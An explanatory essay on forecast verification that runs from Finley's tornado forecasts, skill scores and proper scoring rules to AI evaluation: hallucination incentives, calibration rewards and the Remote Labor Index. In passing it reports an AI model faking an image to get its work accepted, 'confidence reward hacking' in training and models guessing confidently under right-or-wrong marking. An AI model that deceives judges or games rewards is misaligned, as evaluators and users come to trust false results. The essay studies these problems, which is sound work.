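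Clayton argued in 1889 that forecasts should be compared with climatology, the average weather of a place. He wrote that everyone ought to know the climate where they live, so forecasts are valuable only if they are more accurate than those averages. He also wanted the averages to come from earlier years instead of from the period under test. Murphy agrees that using averages from the test period understates skill. A forecaster who realises that an unusually wet spring is coming gets no credit for it if the baseline already includes that spring's rain.

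### Equitability

Forecasters with no skill should not be able to improve their expected score by changing how they guess. Lev Gandin and Murphy formalized this requirement in 1992. For yes/no forecasts, a score is equitable if random forecasts, constant "yes" forecasts and constant "no" forecasts all have the same expected score, normally zero. They also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four entries in the contingency table, with weights that depend only on how common the event is.

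Accuracy fails the first requirement. With Finley's tornadoes, always saying "no" scores 98.2%, tossing a coin about 50% and always saying "yes" 1.8%. Peirce's formula gives all three an expected score of zero, and it also meets the second requirement. Gilbert's score gives zero to both constant forecasts, but random forecasts average slightly more than zero in small samples. *Equitability revisited* therefore objects to the modern name for Gilbert's score, the equitable threat score.

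The error in Gilbert's score is trivial once there are more than a few dozen forecasts, but other scores have much larger errors. *Equitability revisited* gives the example of 1,000 forecasts of an event that occurs 2% of the time. Random forecasts then average about −0.5 on the odds ratio skill score, which rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1. This is because someone who raises 20 alarms at random will usually hit none of the 20 events, and a forecaster with no hits scores −1. The average gets close to zero only with more than 25,000 forecasts. The paper proposes dropping Gandin and Murphy's second requirement and rescaling such scores so that guessing earns zero.

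### An invented example from AI testing

Finley's problem comes up whenever an AI evaluator looks for something rare. In an invented example, a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 test runs, and an automatic detector flags 30 runs, 10 of them correctly. The detector classifies 970 runs correctly, or 97%, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly. Flagging 30 runs at random would catch 0.6 cheating runs on average, so Gilbert's score is (10 − 0.6) ÷ (40 − 0.6), or 0.24. Peirce's score is 10 ÷ 20 − 20 ÷ 980, or 0.48.

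Now suppose a looser detector flags 150 runs and catches 16 of the 20. Its Gilbert score is only 0.09, but its Peirce score is 0.66, so the two scores disagree about which detector is better. If a flag only means that somebody reads the record of the run, 120 extra readings may be a fair price for six more cases of cheating. If a flag cuts off a customer's work, 134 wrongful interruptions are probably too many. An evaluator who publishes all four counts lets readers decide this for themselves. (A detector that gives probabilities instead of flags needs another kind of measure, such as the Brier score.)

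### Guessing as a baseline for AI tests

The simplest baseline for a multiple-choice test is guessing. A score of 60% gives a skill of 0.2 if each question has two options and 0.5 if each has five.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions about images, drawn from ten existing AI tests. On one set of 192 questions, people who could study the image were right 73.6% of the time when given two answer options and 57.8% when given the original two to five. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time in the first case and about 25% in the second, so the general formula gives skills of 0.47 and 0.44. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from having fewer lucky guesses.

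### People as a baseline: the Remote Labor Index

For a test of useful work, a more informative baseline is what a competent person would produce. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and product design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

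The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This is very fast progress, and the baseline makes it easy to understand.

The baseline is also demanding. The freelancers had done 89 earlier jobs on average and chose which of their old projects to sell, and the researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 projects collected from them. Each agent therefore competes with a finished, successful project by an experienced professional. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of it, so 100% is not the score to expect from a typical human.

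Mazeika and colleagues describe the judging as highly reliable because the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Like Finley's percentage, this figure is high mostly because one outcome is so common: almost every project fails, and judges agree by failing it. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The judges may well have been careful, and the researchers did recheck the successes, but the agreement figure isn't evidence of that care. The usual correction for chance agreement, a statistic called kappa, is the same as Heidke's score when there are two categories. Agreement would be more informative now, because two judges who each passed 40% of projects at random would agree only 52% of the time.

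Part of the early rise may also come from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. Running an old model under the new conditions would separate the effect of the conditions from that of better models.

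The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it tuned on earlier models until the pass rate matched the human judges' rate of about 3%. On newer models, the AI judge passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when human judges passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is somewhat useful for comparing models with each other, but not with people.

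Human working time was a poor baseline for difficulty in the Remote Labor Index, where agents' success did not fall as the human time rose. METR's time horizons are based on the idea that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The freelancers also reported their own times, though Brand and Burnham note that these correlate well with pay.

### Weak and missing human baselines

Many AI tests have a much worse human baseline than this, or none. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of image understanding. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without stating how many people took part. Only one report mentioned a time limit for the human participants.

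Such details can decide whether a model counts as better than people. In the same study, 13 of 20 models beat participants who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat participants who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The published human score on V*, a test of fine detail, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants chose between two options and reached 60.6% at best, possibly because the details were too small to see on their screens.

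Some well-known baselines use data from very few people. The "human performance" figure for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, came from one graduate student, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

Evaluators often compare a new model with older ones instead. This is rather like using persistence as the baseline, because it shows change but not whether the new model is good enough for any use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this practice as one reason why test scores have outpaced economic effects. The three work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that now grades models on its own routine work by the standards it applies to staff. Hong reported in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the employee standard.

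*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers who have a human baseline to state how many people took the test, how uncertain their scores are and how their conditions differed from the model's. It asks developers without one to explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the whole standard. It found that many of the recommended details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three developers' reports.

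## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

The scores that Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle devised for Finley's tornado forecasts all require a yes-or-no forecast. A forecaster who thinks a tornado has a 10% chance must therefore choose "yes" or "no", and the better choice depends on the score. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, list the probability above which saying "yes" improves each score. This threshold is 50% for accuracy. For Peirce's score it is close to the event's long-run frequency, which is about 2% for Finley's tornadoes. For Gilbert's score it depends on the forecaster's record, and is about 19% for someone with Finley's record. At a 10% chance, the same forecaster should therefore say "yes" if scored by Peirce's method but "no" if scored by Gilbert's.

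### Brier's score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote that forecasters often had to choose between ignoring the verification scheme and "hedging" or "playing the system" to improve their scores. It was often easier to analyse how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that influenced the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He thought this was difficult and perhaps impossible in general, but believed he had achieved it for forecasts stated as probabilities.

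For every possible outcome, Brier took the forecast probability f and subtracted E, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. He squared each difference, added the squares together and averaged the totals over all n forecasts:

P = (1/n) × Σ Σ (f − E)²

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance on a day when it rains scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)², or 0.18. Scores run from 0 for a forecaster who is certain and right to 2 for one who is certain and wrong, so lower is better.

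Brier's example was a set of ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, the best possible score for a constant forecast. By the general formula for skill, the real forecasts were 55% of the way from that score to a perfect one. Nobody could have known in advance that 30% was the right constant, though, and a forecaster who relied on a long-run average of, say, 20% would have scored 0.44.

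When there are only two outcomes, the two squares are always equal, so meteorologists now usually keep just one. The modern Brier score for a single forecast is (p − x)², where p is the probability of rain and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Dropping the second square halves Brier's figures.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q but reports p. If it rains the score is (1 − p)², and if it stays dry the score is p². The expected score is therefore

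q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term depends only on q, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The expectation is calculated from the forecaster's own belief, which may be badly mistaken. A poor forecaster will still get a poor score, but can't expect to improve it by reporting something else.

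Propriety is easy to lose. The linear score is the plain distance between p and x, without the square, and it looks at least as reasonable as Brier's. But its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which for any q below 50% is lowest when p is zero. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes that rain has a 30% chance:

| Reported chance of rain | Linear score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
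|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |

Under the linear score, this forecaster does best by saying that rain is impossible. In everyday speech, "30%" would be the hedge, but Wilson and Ebert point out that meteorologists who write about scoring often use the word the other way. Murphy and Epstein defined hedging in 1967 as giving a forecast that differs from the forecaster's judgement, so here "no rain" is the hedge.

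The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in that it penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily. If an event occurs after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, and after a forecast of 0.1% it is 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero scores infinity.

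The choice of score matters for rare events. In the invented example of a model that cheats in 2% of test runs, a detector that always reports a 2% chance has a Brier score of 0.0196, and one that always reports zero has 0.0200. The logarithmic score separates them completely because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero when the event happens, but this means a single careless zero can ruin a long, otherwise good record. Developers use the logarithmic score in the first stage of training language models. Perplexity, which OpenAI has suggested as a measure for limiting AI, is another form of it.

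### Propriety against equitability

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008) that no score for probability forecasts can be both proper and equitable. An equitable score gives all unskilled forecasts the same expected score, which sounds as desirable for probabilities as for yes/no forecasts.

Write S₁(p) for the score when the event occurs and S₀(p) for the score when it does not. A forecaster who believes q expects (1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p). If honesty is best, the slope of this expression must be zero where p equals q, which requires

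S₀′(p) ÷ S₁′(p) = −p ÷ (1 − p)

This ratio changes with p. Now let θ be the event's long-run frequency. If every constant forecast has the same expected score, the slope has to be zero for every p when q equals θ, and that requires

S₀′(p) ÷ S₁′(p) = −θ ÷ (1 − θ)

This ratio is fixed, so no score can satisfy both equations.

The table above shows the conflict for a place where it rains on 30% of days. A constant forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a constant 50% and 0.30 for a constant zero. A proper score has to favour the 30% forecast, because that is the honest forecast of someone who knows only how often it rains.

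Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that equitability is largely irrelevant to probability forecasts, though it still matters for yes/no forecasts. This seems right, since a forecaster who always gives the long-run average, say 30%, at least knows the climate. But skill then has no unique zero, so a forecasting system can have negative skill against the long-run average and positive skill against random probabilities. They suggest either requiring a system to beat the best of all unskilled forecasts or dropping the word "skill" and comparing scores. Their proof covers scores that average a separate result for each forecast. They suspect, but have not proved, that the conflict between equitability and rewarding honest probabilities extends to all other scores.

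### How a skill score can lose propriety

The Brier skill score is 1 − B ÷ B_ref, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and B_ref is the baseline's. If the baseline comes from earlier years, B_ref is a fixed number and the skill score is still proper. But meteorologists often calculate the baseline from the period under test, so B_ref also depends on the weather the forecaster is trying to predict.

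In an invented ten-day test, one of the first nine days was wet, and the forecaster thinks rain has a 50% chance on the last day. If it rains, the frequency of rain over the test is 20% and B_ref is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If it stays dry, B_ref is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Dividing by the smaller number makes an error on a dry day count almost twice as much as the same error on a wet one. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill by reporting a chance of 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.16), or 36%, instead of the 50% they believe.

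The effect disappears as the number of forecasts grows, because a single day then hardly changes the baseline. It is also easy to overlook. Jolliffe and Stephenson themselves called the skill score strictly proper in slides that announced the result of *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score* before the paper came out.

### From Cooke to public rain probabilities

Meteorologists had discussed attaching numbers to their confidence long before Brier. W. E. Cooke, a forecaster in Western Australia, published *Weighting Forecasts* in 1906. His colleagues long regarded it as the first work on the subject, but Murphy (1998) reports in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* that earlier discussions had since come to light. Cleve Hallenbeck's 1920 article *Forecasting Precipitation in Percentages of Probability* proposed something close to the modern rain forecast.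 In a 1944 paper that Lyons quotes on a blog about the origins of the Brier score, Brier argued that probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and easier to verify.

By 1950 the Weather Bureau had been using Brier's score for several months on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Some people objected at first, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to "disillusionment" at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence. His table of 85 forecasts shows why they might have been disillusioned. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and 7% of those below 20%. The forecasters could tell likely rain from unlikely rain, but their high probabilities were much too high.

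The American weather service began routinely issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, nearly 60 years after Cooke's article and 15 years after Brier published a suitable score. Murphy and Winkler write in *Probability forecasting in meteorology* that this programme made meteorology the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

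### Right-or-wrong marking of AI models

Most AI tests still mark each answer as either right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models make. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers choose their data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up favoring models that guess over equally knowledgeable models that admit when they are unsure.

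Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing would have been sensible on a test that gives points only for right answers, since even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but an honest "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 a fair answer with factual errors might get.

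The other half of their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The logarithmic score rewards calibrated predictions at this stage, but a calibrated model can still produce falsehoods because it cannot work out an arbitrary fact it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the theory predicts it will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong marking discourages this. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A change from a proper score to an improper one would explain that, but one chart of one model is weak evidence.

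### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and taking away t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model with probability c of being right then expects

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip.)

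| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% sure answer | Expected score of an 80% sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Exam boards have long penalized wrong answers, for example in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how sure it must be before answering. Kalai and colleagues also want to add penalties to the main tests, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

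In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with four models and the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and says nothing if the two answers disagree. The table gives the average score per question without and with the precaution:

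| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated to the model | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The precaution lowered every model's score when there was no penalty, so a developer watching only accuracy would have rejected it. It raised every score when there was a penalty, even if the questions did not mention one. These results therefore support using penalties more strongly than they support announcing them. Announcing the penalty did improve the models' ordinary answers, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had never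 answered.

### Which AI tests penalise confident errors

Penalizing wrong answers changes the ranking of some models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8% (Kalai and colleagues, 2026). Although o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives GPT-5-mini about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. Anthropic used a "net score" with this penalty for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The penalty discourages only answers that are more likely wrong than right, which is too lenient for many purposes.

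The testing company Artificial Analysis reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. According to the website Live in the Future, in the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, or about 37% of the whole test.

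*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November, the lowest of any model with at least 45% accuracy. That means it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 38 per 100 questions and GPT-5.5 about −54. The comparison is rough, because the test was updated in November and the two models may have faced different versions. Still, the result shows that a model can make very few confident errors while answering a fairly large share of questions correctly.

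Humanity's Last Exam, a test with questions from dozens of fields, uses accuracy as its main score but also reports each model's calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Brier had made a related point in 1950, when he wrote that the usefulness of forecasts depends on how many are close to 0% or 100%, as well as on how closely they match observed frequencies. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones, so it would be a better measure than calibration error to report alongside accuracy.

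### Training with proper scores

Developers can change how they reward models in training without waiting for the tests to change. The usual way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks its answer at random, according to the probability it assigns to each, gets the largest expected reward by putting all its probability on the most likely answer. *SanSi* (2026) explains that such a reward therefore trains the answer and not the probability. The linear score has the same flaw, because it rewards a forecaster for reporting a 30% chance as zero. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that models trained this way are likely to be overconfident.

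Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = x − (q − x)², where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If an answer has probability c of being right and the model reports c, the expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c². This rises with c, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

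The logarithmic score is proper but doesn't work in the same way. A model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. It could raise its score to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score with limited penalties avoids this problem.

Their results were good on the kind of question used in training. They trained a fairly small model, with about 7 billion parameters, on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with the usual reward. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers, was 0.03, against 0.37 with the usual reward. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be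 certain would get 0.37. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The gains carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training with the usual reward and 0.40 before either kind of training. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy is still too big to take the stated confidence at face value.

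Damani's reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. A penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) gives the same incentive as a scheme that pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "I don't know". Suppose an evaluator asks a question under every threshold from 0 to 1, and the model gives its answer whenever t is below its confidence q. The average score is then

½ × (1 + x − (q − x)²)

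which is Damani's reward apart from the constants. A test with one threshold only reveals whether a model's confidence is above or below that line, but a test with many thresholds rewards the model for having the right confidence throughout.

Other researchers have since used similar methods. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward, and uses the confidence the model expresses both during its reasoning and at the end. The gains are sometimes modest. In one comparison in *SanSi*, a reward based on the Brier score gave a calibration error of 0.129, against 0.149 for ordinary training on the correct answers.

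Training also may not find the honest policy, even when honesty provably earns the highest expected reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, which presumably means that models earned reward through their stated confidence without becoming better calibrated.

### Objections to penalties

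Any single penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer varies. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift. They also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful only when the question mentions a penalty. Testing it with and without a stated penalty, as they did on SimpleQA, would show how much its caution depends on that statement.

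Marking every answer as right, wrong or "I don't know" also ignores the size of the error, as the common version of the Heidke score does. There is no obvious category for an answer such as "probably some time in autumn", which was true of Kalai's birthday and might have been all the user needed. Many tests use another language model to mark the answers, and these models sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right, which weakens the penalty for wrong answers.

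*Innovation* (2026) raises a more theoretical problem with an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the collection of documents the model learns from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. This is a fair criticism of the framework as an account of truth, but it doesn't affect the argument about marking, which requires only that somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones.

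The weakest part of the argument is the claim that evaluation scoring causes models to hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that evaluations do not do so directly, and says only that they set the wrong incentives. The SimpleQA experiment shows that penalties would favour one precaution, but no developer changed a model in response. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which chooses its own training rewards and could penalise confident errors however public leaderboards score them. Even a proper score leaves other incentives in place, such as the blame a forecaster expects for missing a storm.

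## Hedging that a scoring rule does not remove

A proper score makes honesty the best policy only for a forecaster who cares about nothing else. Real forecasters also think about complaints, their employers' interests and sometimes the courts. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q, reports p and wants a good Brier score, but also expects complaints if it rains. People complain more the lower the forecast was, so let the complaints cost k(1 − p). The expected total cost is

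(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + kq(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but can publish a different probability, p. If the event happens, the forecaster receives a Brier penalty of (1 − p)² and complaints that count as a further penalty of k(1 − p). If it doesn't happen, the only penalty is the Brier penalty of p². The expected total penalty is lowest when p equals q(1 + k/2), up to a limit of 100%. If the forecaster minds the complaints about a forecast of zero as much as the Brier penalty for it, k is 1, and a belief of 20% becomes a forecast of 30%. This exaggeration raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.01 but lowers the expected penalty from complaints by 0.02.

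### Consistency, quality and value

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called consistency, quality and value three kinds of goodness. Hedging is a failure of consistency, because the forecast does not match what the forecaster believes. In Wilson and Ebert's example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 50% chance but says 20% is hedging, whether or not the event happens.

Murphy argued that a loss of consistency directly affects a forecast's quality and value. If a forecaster's judgment of a 50% chance of rain was sound, saying 20% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.34, which is a loss of quality. The loss of value depends on who uses the forecast. A builder who can cover fresh concrete for $300 or risk $1,000 of rain damage should cover it when the chance of rain is above 30%. Relying on the 20% forecast, the builder would leave it uncovered, at an expected loss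 of $500 instead of $300. With a milder hedge, from 50% to 40%, this builder would still cover the concrete and lose nothing by the hedge.

Consistency is also the hardest of the three to check. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, point out that it is the only one completely under the forecaster's control, but that other people seldom have access to the forecaster's judgement. Their detailed comparison of 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City with the observations could not show whether the forecasters had believed what they forecast.

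### The 1972 survey of American forecasters

In May and June 1972, Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed the National Weather Service forecasters who issued rain probabilities. An earlier survey at the Travelers Weather Service had suggested that probability forecasting had unresolved problems. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters how their official probabilities differed from their own judgements, and why. Of 1,015 questionnaires, 689 came back.

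About half of the forecasters were affected by their impressions of how the public interpreted rain probabilities. Some responded by moving their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, which might turn 80% into 100%. Others moved theirs towards the long-run average, which might turn 80% into 60%.

The survey relied on forecasters' own accounts, and its published summary does not give the size of the adjustments. They might not show up in the service's overall record, because adjustments in opposite directions partly cancel in pooled forecasts. A service can therefore be well calibrated as a whole even though many of its forecasters don't report quite what they believe, so the survey does not contradict the earlier finding on American forecasters. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that they could produce reliable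 probabilities.

Murphy and Winkler found that forecasters themselves were somewhat confused about probabilities, and recommended training for them and a brochure for the public. They also wanted forecasters to work out more of their forecasts as probabilities first, and convert them to yes or no for the public only where necessary.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

The best-known case of overstated rain comes from The Weather Channel, a private company. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) recorded the forecasts on the company's website once a day from November 2004 to January 2006, because the company kept no archive. They started with one place in each of the 50 states and dropped eight where the nearest suitable weather station was too far away or at too different an elevation. They compared the remaining 169,163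 forecasts, which ranged from the same day to nine days ahead, with hourly rain records for the same daytime hours.

When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. This was no small corner of the data, since 20% was the most common same-day forecast, with 4,930 cases. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, and Bickel and Kim thought people could take them at face value. The bias was much worse in the warmer half of the year:

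| Forecasts | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, October to March | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| Same day, April to September | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Eight days ahead, whole year | 26.5% | 21.3% |

The same-day forecasts still had considerable skill. Their Brier skill score against the long-run frequency of rain was 36%, while an older sample of National Weather Service forecasts, averaged over all lead times, scored about 31%. Forecasts made eight and nine days ahead had negative skill, so people would have done better using the long-run frequency.

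*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compares private forecasters with the government service more directly. It analyses almost 13 million forecasts from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, covering November 2008 to October 2010. The government's day-ahead forecasts beat both companies'. Its three-day-ahead forecasts were also biased, but they understated the chance of rain, by 6 percentage points on average.

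The Weather Channel's low probabilities look better in this later period. In two of the study's regional tables, *TWC West* and *TWC Southeast*, it rained after 16% and 17% of the 20% forecasts. But these figures combine lead times of one to nine days and leave out same-day forecasts, so they do not show that the company had corrected the forecasts behind the 5.5%.

### The commercial explanation

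The usual explanation is that viewers punish unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* relays a passage from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, in which people don't mind an unexpectedly nice day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. A company that depends on its audience therefore gains by reporting a 5% or 10% chance of rain as 20%. The forecaster in the formula above has the same incentive.

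The bias is well documented, and the company has admitted to it, but the evidence for a commercial motive is much weaker. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist at The Weather Channel, do not mention one and suggest that the editing software may have caused the bias. Forecasters at the company edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than changing the probabilities directly. A program then adjusted the underlying numbers as little as possible to fit the new description. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it treated 5% and 20% largely alike.

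This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the commercial one. Somebody chose the 29% line and left the tool in use, and viewers' complaints may have influenced both decisions. The government service's bias towards dry forecasts also fits the commercial explanation, though the two organisations used different methods. An internal record of what forecasters believed before editing would show which explanation is right much better than any number of comparisons with rain gauges.

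Silver also wrote that commercial forecasters avoid saying 50%, because it sounds indecisive, and flip a coin to choose between 40% and 60%. Marginal Revolution's *What's the chance of rain?* (2012) quotes the passage. Bickel and Kim's counts support only part of this. In same-day forecasts, The Weather Channel said 50% on 909 occasions, more often than 40% or 60%. Eight days ahead, it said 50% only 95 times and 60% 4,082 times, but people at the company rarely edited forecasts that far ahead, so the strongest avoidance of 50% came from a computer. The company may have programmed it that way, and a conference version of the later study, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, blames the company's "forecasting policies and tools".

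### The ban on the word "tornado"

Government forecasters have also held back for reasons unrelated to any score. The army's Signal Service banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts for fear of alarming the public. According to *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999), the ban kept John Finley's predictions from the public after 1886.

The civilian Weather Bureau kept the ban on the word "tornado". Its forecasters occasionally wrote of "destructive" local storms instead, as on the morning of 27 May 1896, before a tornado killed people in St. Louis. One official in Oklahoma complained that residents fled to their cellars in every thunderstorm, and thought the damp in them had killed more people than all the tornadoes ever had.

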